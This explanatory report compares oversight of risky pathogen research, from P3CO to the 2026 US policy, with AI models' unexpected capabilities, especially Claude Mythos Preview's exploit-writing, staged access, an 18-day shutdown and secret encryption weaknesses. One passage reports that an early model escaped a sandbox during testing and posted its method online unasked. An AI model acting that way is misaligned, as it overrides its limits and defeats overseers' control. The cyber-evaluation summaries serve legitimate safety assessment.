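In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy to replace P3CO. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May, so nobody found out how well it would work.

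### The suspensions of 2025

According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the order told agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and gave the White House 120 days to write a new policy. That deadline fell in early September 2025, but the policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Some critics of the research were pleased at first. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the order a major step, according to Reason (2025). Lipsitch also cautiously supported it. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop useful, low-risk studies.

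The NIH had to apply this wording to thousands of grants in a few weeks. It also told grant holders to look for dangerous work in their own laboratories by 30 June, according to a University of Maine notice to its researchers. In July the NIH suspended 40 projects. Reason reports that even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list because it included bacteria and fungi that posed very little danger to the public.

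About half of the 40 projects involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses themselves. These details come from 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and a particular kind of change, and still needed seven exemptions. The 2025 order covered any infectious agent or toxin, so it was likely to catch research it wasn't meant to stop.

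The government does not seem to have used this suspension to study the risks. It commissioned no successor to the Gryphon assessment, and most of the work during these months went into writing the policy.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home or abroad. Research counts as dangerous if it passes two tests. It must aim at, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

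1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it, or making a vaccine less effective
3. making it resist drugs or other measures, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

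It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as enough hospital admissions to impair the health system.

The first item includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear that no immune system could recognise them. The seventh item would cover an experiment like American scientists' 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

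The list is broad, so much depends on the second test. A laboratory studying how tuberculosis resists a drug could easily fall under the third item. Whether the government prohibits the study then depends on what the experiment "could" do to society, and the definition includes trade losses and harm from published information as well as epidemics. A footnote adds that the benefits for vaccines and treatments "should be weighed" against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's opening, where such research should not happen in any circumstance.

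A proposal that might lead to one of the outcomes, without a substantial risk of doing so, counts as "potential" dangerous research. The government can fund it after a review:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the proposal qualifies.
2. The university's review committee helps the scientist analyse the risks and plan changes that would keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. If the agency is considering funding the project, it sends the plan to a single national review body whose members have no conflicts of interest.
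4. That body makes a recommendation, within 90 days "to the extent practicable" or 30 for urgent cases.

The body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists said their work did not qualify. This clearly improves on P3CO, under which nobody outside the funding agency routinely checked the proposals it decided not to refer. Publishing the members' names and an annual report on their recommendations should also help.

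### The duty to stop and report

Scientists cannot always predict what an altered pathogen will do. The policy therefore requires them to keep checking during the work and to stop if the nature of the work changes.

| What the scientist finds | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| A project that nobody sent to the review body may now be potentially dangerous | Halt, analyse the risks and inform the funder |
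| The risk of a reviewed project has increased | Halt and notify the university and funder, who decide whether the safety plan or review needs to change |
| Any federally funded project may now meet the full definition of dangerous | Halt immediately and notify the university and funder within 24 hours |

Someone who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

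A halt-and-notify rule suits surprises better than advance approval does, because it does not require anyone to predict them. The hard part is knowing when it applies. An earlier NIH grant shows why. The grant, to the research group EcoHealth Alliance, paid for experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of bat coronaviruses. Its conditions required the scientists to stop and tell the NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In October 2021 an NIH official told Congress that mice infected with one such virus had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported it immediately. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in a routine progress report in 2018. (The NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.)

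That condition included a number, yet the two sides still disagreed about whether anyone had broken it. The 2026 rule includes none, so scientists must judge whether a result "may" meet a definition that specialists find unclear, and they may be punished for judging wrongly. Honest scientists therefore have reason to report too much, while careless ones have reason to avoid checking their results. The policy also does not specify what should happen to the organism after the halt, even though the virus still exists once the experiment stops.

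### Who the policy leaves out

A company that takes no federal money can still do any of this research legally. The policy only "strongly encourages" them to adopt equivalent checks, though failing to do so may affect future funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all American work of this kind would require new legislation.

The policy also leaves a smaller gap inside universities. An institution with federal life-science funding must look for dangerous research supported by private donors or companies and report it to its main federal funder once a year. The policy encourages the institution to prevent that research but does not forbid it. News of a dangerous virus could therefore take up to a year to reach the funder, compared with 24 hours for federal projects. The recombinant DNA guidelines had the same weakness, since companies could also ignore them, but the consequences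 here could be worse because an influenza virus can spread on its own.

### Still waiting in December

The existing suspensions will continue until agencies have issued guidance and the national review body exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Reviewers can then consider the projects NIH has flagged.

The review body was due by 18 October, 90 days after the policy. The deadline for the guidance is less clear because one section of the policy gives agencies 180 days and another gives them 120. The NIH has adopted the shorter period, which ended on 17 November.

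There was no sign of the NIH's guidance by early December. Harvard Medical School was still advising researchers to watch for it in *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes that already included notices from mid-November. ASPR said that a federally funded outside research centre would run the review body and that more details would follow. By then, the scientists whose projects the NIH suspended in July 2025 had been waiting for more than 16 months, and the NIH had added at least a few projects to the list of suspended projects, according to 虎嗅网.

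### What the two sides want

Critics such as Lipsitch and Ebright accept that most research on pathogens is useful. They object to creating viruses that could start a pandemic, because an accident could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk, and because they don't think the benefits have been shown. Scientists may learn little about other strains from how one strain became transmissible in ferrets. Health officials often get samples too late to act on a worrying change, and researchers can develop vaccines without first making a pandemic virus. Lipsitch has argued that safer methods, such as studying single viral proteins or weakened strains, could answer most of the same questions.

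Defenders reply that viruses undergo similar changes in nature anyway. When H5N1 appeared in American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists searched its genes for changes that earlier laboratory work had linked to infection in mammals. The earlier work was useful here, but much of this knowledge came from less risky studies, and nobody has shown that the ferret experiments changed what officials did. The defenders' case is stronger for ordinary research that a broad rule restricts by mistake.

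The American Society for Microbiology supported strong oversight but warned that shutting down the categories of research in the new policy "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats" (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would do little to address Lipsitch's main objection, that even a rare accident could do too much harm.

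The NIH's leaders see the policy as a turning point, and the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls it the first explicit prohibition on this research. Yet *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that scientists on both sides complained about the wording. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said agencies might apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases.

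If a ban is vague, a cautious tuberculosis laboratory may give up harmless work, while a confident flu laboratory may go ahead with a risky experiment after declaring that it carries no substantial risk.

### Did the pauses buy time?

The pauses held back some experiments, but how much harm this prevented depends on the disputed risk of a pandemic per laboratory-year. If each of the 11 projects that stayed paused after 2014 would otherwise have done a full laboratory-year of risky work every year for three years, the pause prevented 33 laboratory-years of such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate implies that this avoided a 0.3% to 4% chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier's implies a chance of about one in a billion. The first figure is probably too high, because not every project would have produced a virus that spreads between people. The pause also did not apply to laboratories in other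 countries that had their own funding.

The pauses produced few findings that could change anyone's mind, partly because nobody can be sure what an altered virus will do without making it. The NIH scientists who tested recombinant DNA in the 1970s could use a mouse virus that does not seem to infect people. Flu researchers can similarly use a weakened strain, but then they have to argue about whether the dangerous strain would behave the same way.

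This excuse covers only half the problem, because nobody needs to alter a virus to find out how often laboratory workers become infected. If the true rate were 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in 1,500 laboratory-years would be about 5%. The records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used covered more than that, so a few years of compulsory, honest reporting from every high-containment laboratory could have shown whether their rate was about right. Such reporting could not have confirmed a figure as low as Fouchier's, and he could still have said that his laboratory was safer than average. But it would have narrowed the dispute, and Gryphon had identified the missing data by 2016. Publishing laboratories' incident reports, as the NIH proposed in August 2026, would be a start.

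The rules changed after each pause, mostly because officials had finished writing new ones. The Gryphon assessment is a partial exception, since it helped the biosecurity board narrow its focus to a small subset of experiments. The 2026 policy returned to a much broader definition, probably more because of Covid-19 than because of any measurement of laboratory risk. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

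The American government would probably have written some rules without the pauses. Officials were already working on oversight in early 2012, and the accidents of 2014 would have put pressure on them. But the funding pause does seem to have led directly to the Gryphon study, because the White House announced the two together. The 2025 suspension is harder to defend, because officials could have written the new policy while the 2024 policy was in force and suspended only the few projects that critics feared.

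None of the three pauses required anyone to learn anything before it ended. The first had an end date, which the scientists let pass. The other two were to last until the government had a new procedure. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, but it sets no accident rate, safety record or demonstrated benefit that would lead the government to relax the ban or extend it to private laboratories. Officials could therefore hold the review on time in 2030 and have the same argument again.

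## How do AI models come to have capabilities their developers did not expect?

The flu researchers of 2011 at least knew which property they were trying to give their viruses, whereas AI developers mostly try to make a model better in general and then find out what else it has learned to do. Sometimes it has learned an ability that they neither aimed for nor expected to be so strong.

A language model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American AI company Anthropic, lists fairly typical training data: public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In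 the second stage, developers set the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and reinforce the behaviour that scores well. Nobody writes an ability into the model at either stage. A model learns to add, for example, because some of the text contains sums and adding is a good way to predict the answers.

### Why the average is easier to forecast

Developers track the first stage with one number, the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula:

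loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

where p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of text. Researchers estimate the other values by training small models. E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model gets.

Forecasting even the predictable part of training takes careful work. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. It worked well when they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but with only 4 or 16 they couldn't get a reliable formula.

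The loss is an average over every kind of text, so it can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.1 when the model acquires it. The overall loss falls by

(5 − 0.1) ÷ 100,000 = 0.000049

which nobody would notice.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Many useful or dangerous tasks consist of a series of steps that all have to succeed. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task with probability

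0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or 4%. At 99% per step, the figure is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also work out how long a task can be before the model's chance of completing it falls to one half. If p is the reliability per step, the length is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
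|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps |

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. If a tester records only whether the whole task succeeded, the measured success rate will stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly, even if the model has been improving steadily. When a model gets each step right 90% of the time, a tester who tries a 30-step task 20 times has about a 42% chance of seeing no success, and could easily report that the model can't do the task.

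The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues gave real models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of the first group tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem and could handle much longer tasks. Real tasks may therefore be harder or easier than the calculation implies, but the sharp rise is likely either way.

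### The argument over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but at that size scores rose abruptly. Loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, had by contrast followed its forecast while computing power grew more than ten-million-fold.

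One case shows how developers can misread a failure. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suspected that the model's design had caused the failure and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no major redesign.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps in models' abilities came mainly from how researchers scored the tests. More than 92% of the claimed jumps on one large collection of tests were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct digits, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They also gave the smaller models more questions and found that these models had already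 been doing slightly better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supported their view by finding that, even under gradual scoring, performance on two sets of exam questions turned upwards at a certain level of loss.

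For someone worried about harm, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one, because an attacker who completes 25 of the 30 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. But Schaeffer and colleagues' point is still useful, since a tester who measures each step separately may see progress well before models start to complete the whole task.

### How well forecasts work now

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. One test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a smooth one in another.

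*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results, predicting test scores to within three percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. But it fits its formula only to models already scoring at least five points above chance. This is reasonable for forecasting how fast a known ability will improve, but it leaves out abilities that have not yet appeared, which are the most likely to surprise people.

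Some of the uncertainty may come from luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced a small model's final layers with random numbers and retrained it, repeating this 80 times with different random numbers. When a tenth of the new training text came from a multiple-choice exam, some of the models learned to answer in the right format and others scored close to zero. The split remained under gradual scoring. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

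The chance of learning a skill may therefore rise gradually with model size, even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. Zhao and colleagues could see this only because their models were cheap enough to train many times. The developer of a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability, can't normally afford to train it again to see whether it would turn out differently.

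*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from looking inside 30 small models during training. An internal component that forms early predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. Howe then designed an artificial language to fool the method. The simple version of the method gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, but an improved version gave none. The method requires researchers to know which ability they are looking for and what comes before it, and Howe has not shown that it works on frontier models.

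### Abilities that testers miss

A model may also have an ability that nobody finds until someone prompts it better, gives it better tools or lets it work for longer. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out their reasoning improved their answers to maths problems only in models with more than about 100 billion parameters. Anyone who tried the method only on a smaller model would have concluded that it didn't work.

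Anthropic's *System Card* describes a more recent case, a test in which the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, made the code 190 times faster with the standard software for running the test and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Mythos Preview, the newer and generally stronger model, made it 399 times faster with the standard software. Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of skilled human work, so a tester who used only the standard software would have put Opus 4.6 below that level.

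Testers also make ordinary mistakes. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could normally take in at once, and that it had marked correct answers on a cybersecurity test as wrong. Both errors made models look weaker than they were, and the company acknowledged finding some problems late in its evaluation.

Testers can conclude that a model has an ability if it succeeds at a task, but they can't rule the ability out if it fails, because the test may be at fault. The people who later use the model will often have more time and ideas than the testers did, so they may find abilities the testers missed.

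### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, mainly because it was so good at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to take control of it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to write exploits. The ability followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

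The surprise was how good the model was at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic already tested its models for hacking ability, and a model that understands software well enough to fix a flaw has much of what it needs to exploit one. But only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

The best-known comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had them write exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the exercise into a test of 250 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of them, about 72%.

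Part of this jump comes from the way errors compound over many steps. If an exploit took 30 equally hard steps, raising the success rate from just under 1% to 72% would require reliability per step to rise from about 85% to 99%. That looks smaller than the jump in final scores, but the error rate per step would still have to fall by a factor of about 14, a big improvement between one model and the next.

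The Firefox result is also narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's defences and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 even improved. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have spent its time in the original test on those two flaws, which were the most promising, without being able to exploit them, so that test had understated its ability.

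At first, Anthropic had few other ways to measure the change because no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough. Two harder tests appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

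| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws used to take full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| AISI network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI network: complete takeovers in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The two AISI rows show results from the same attempts, counted in steps and in completed attacks. Mythos Preview completed about 40% more steps than Opus 4.6 and was the first model to complete an attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

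### A break or a faster trend?

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into a single scale. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. If that trend had held, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

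The evidence was weaker for the model's ability to find flaws in the first place. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. One start-up said that even small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

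AISI measures progress in autonomous cyber capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* left open whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The test could not measure how far the models were above the earlier trends because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

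Progress on Anthropic's own index of general ability also sped up, to between 1.9 and 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on which point the company took as the start of the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers, which it has not published. If so, Anthropic had reasons to expect an unusually strong model that were unavailable to outside forecasters, who worked from past scores.

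The measurements suggest that exploit-writing ability did break from its earlier trend, but by months rather than years. Someone who had extended that trend would have predicted the ability but misjudged when it would arrive.

### What a rule-maker can know, and when

Before a training run, a developer can't produce a reliable list of the abilities that will appear for the first time. It can forecast the loss and make reasonable estimates for abilities that smaller models already show. It can also list dangerous abilities to watch for and test their component steps separately.

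During training, developers can test saved copies of the unfinished model. Anthropic saw early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and had a version in wide internal use by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. But these results go out of date quickly. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had never completed. A government that had tested only the first version would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

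After training, testers can find out much of what a model can do, but they can't rule out abilities that better tools or longer attempts would reveal. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

People who test AI models are in some ways in a much better position than doctors were with radium. Researchers needed decades to learn what radium did to the dial painters, and people had to fall ill first. Testers can run a model thousands of times on real software in a few weeks, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. But testing also carries some risk. When a tester told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a locked-down computer, the model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

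Radium's properties don't change, so what researchers learned from the dial painters still applied to workers 50 years later, whereas a new AI model can make last year's measurements obsolete. Flu researchers face a similar difficulty to AI developers, because they often can't know what an altered virus will do until they have made it. The biologists of the 1970s could learn from a weakened version first. AI developers can similarly study small models, but a small model may lack the dangerous ability altogether. An existing AI model can also become more dangerous when someone writes better software for it, which isn't true of a stored virus.

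## What has been done when a dangerous AI capability appeared?

In 2026, AI companies and the US government tried four interim measures to deal with dangerous abilities in new models. They gave a model only to vetted users, took models offline, kept a discovery secret, and delayed training the next model. Some of these measures are only weeks old, but there is already enough evidence to apply most of the four tests to them.

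### A head start for defenders

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and let people who maintain important software use it first. This is staged access, in which a developer starts with a few vetted users and widens the group as safeguards and defences improve. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners in April included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. They were to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had a comparable model.

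The extra time was therefore mainly for repairing flaws rather than doing research. A flaw stays repaired no matter who later gets hold of a powerful model, but finding one without repairing it makes no one safer and may slightly increase the danger, because more people know about it.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported a total of more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network many websites depend on, found 2,000, 400 of them serious.

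Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published how many serious flaws had reached each stage:

| Serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | about 530 |
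| Repaired | 75 |

The checkers confirmed that 62% of the flaws they examined were serious. At that rate, there would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total. Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and about 2% of those it expected to confirm.

There are some good excuses for this. By convention, software makers have 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it, and much of that period remained. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few of these repairs. But Anthropic acknowledged that many maintainers could not keep up. They were already facing a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

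A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but that average presumably includes only flaws already repaired, so it leaves out the slow ones. Even if all 75 repairs came in the six and a half weeks after the April announcement, that is fewer than two a day. Repairing 3,900 flaws within six months would require more than 20 a day.

Companies had much more success patching their own code. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A company can change its own software immediately, but an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project usually has to wait for a volunteer to fix it. The head start therefore helped organisations that already had security staff the most.

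Anthropic's spending did not match this problem very well. The main shortage was of people to check the reports and design the patches, and more of the money could have gone to them. Besides the $100 million in credits, which partners could use to write repairs as well as find flaws, Anthropic donated only $4 million to open-source security organisations.

### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. It also forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

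This is a forecast of the diffusion lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it. A head start can't last longer than this lag. In October, Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Downloadable models matter especially because users can run them on their own computers and remove the safeguards.

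If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would catch up in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier trend, on which models would have reached its level around November 2026. If downloadable models stayed six or seven months behind that trend, they would not reach that level until May or June 2027. Anthropic's forecast looks reasonable on these figures. The leading companies were closer together, though, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend.

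Staged access reduced the harm Mythos Preview could do, since most attackers could not use it. Some of the repairs would have happened anyway, because public models could already find many flaws. The Firefox figures suggest that the restricted model added a lot, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have helped more defenders, but attackers would probably have gained more at first because they need only one unrepaired flaw.

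In October, Anthropic changed the project's rules by introducing three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply, and moving the existing partners into one of them. It was less specific about when the restrictions would end. It planned to release models of this kind generally once it had developed far stronger safeguards, but it did not give a standard that an outsider could check.

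### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to take offline two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order "an export control directive to suspend all access" to them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Ten days before the order, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. This statement is a reason for caution about such models, but it does not show that a complete shutdown was the best response.

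The order was very effective on the first test, because nobody can misuse a model through a service that is switched off. But it applied to only one company's models, so a determined attacker could use another company's. It also took the two models away from defenders. The customers who patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks were fixing about 100 a day. Without a substitute, losing their model for 18 days would have left roughly 1,800 flaws open for longer. They could have switched to a slightly weaker model, which would have reduced the loss considerably.

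A shutdown adds little on the second test, because testers can attack a safeguard on a private copy of a model, and engineers can repair it there, whether or not the public has access. This is independent learning, in the terms used earlier for oil wells and forests. Talks and joint testing could in principle have taught the government and Anthropic the same things with the models still online. The reason to switch a model off is to protect people during the testing, so the case for doing it depends on how bad the suspected fault is and whether engineers can block the dangerous uses separately.

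A shutdown may still make the talks go faster. After the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, biologists needed the Asilomar conference to reach a decision before they could resume their experiments. A company losing revenue every day has a similar incentive to fix its safeguards. But it also has an incentive to accept whatever condition ends the shutdown soonest, even if that condition does little for safety.

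The government used a milder measure with OpenAI, requesting staged access that limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This let some defenders use the model and would have done less harm if officials had overestimated the danger. A request works only if the company is willing to comply, but a company that has just seen a competitor's models go offline has good reason to take one seriously.

### A secret about encryption

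On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

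These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means replacing the algorithm everywhere people use it, whereas a browser flaw is usually a mistake in one program that its makers can correct. NIST, the US standards agency, has already published replacements, called "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish switching several years from now, but they have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

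Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for the altered H5N1 viruses. In 2012, governments could not agree on which scientists needed the details of those experiments. A bank's IT staff can replace its encryption without knowing how an attack works, but it would help them to know which algorithm is weak, because few organisations can replace everything at once.

The official warnings did not make the choice easier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three federal bodies declared on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice the same day. Both statements could be true if the attacks are expensive or affect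 only some systems, but outsiders can't tell.

They can at least be fairly confident that the discovery is real. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States. The agency saw no immediate threat.

Secrecy protects people only until somebody else finds the same thing. Two companies made the same discovery separately, which suggests that a third could. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since both companies have unusually strong models and similar staff, and without the dates nobody outside can work out how far apart the discoveries were. Switching to new encryption later also won't protect messages that spies record now, because they can read them once they learn how to break the old encryption.

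The New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, except for a small team that would continue in coordination with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

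Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued for careful disclosure because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their statement and added that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

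This is a strong argument against a general pause. Everyone is being told to move to the new standards, so researchers should attack those standards as hard as they can before the move is complete. The argument is less persuasive against a temporary limit on looking for new ways to break the old algorithms, because people already know they should replace those, and a thief could steal each new attack. A small team could continue that work, as the NSA reportedly proposed. However, the NSA is not a neutral supervisor. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than the public would.

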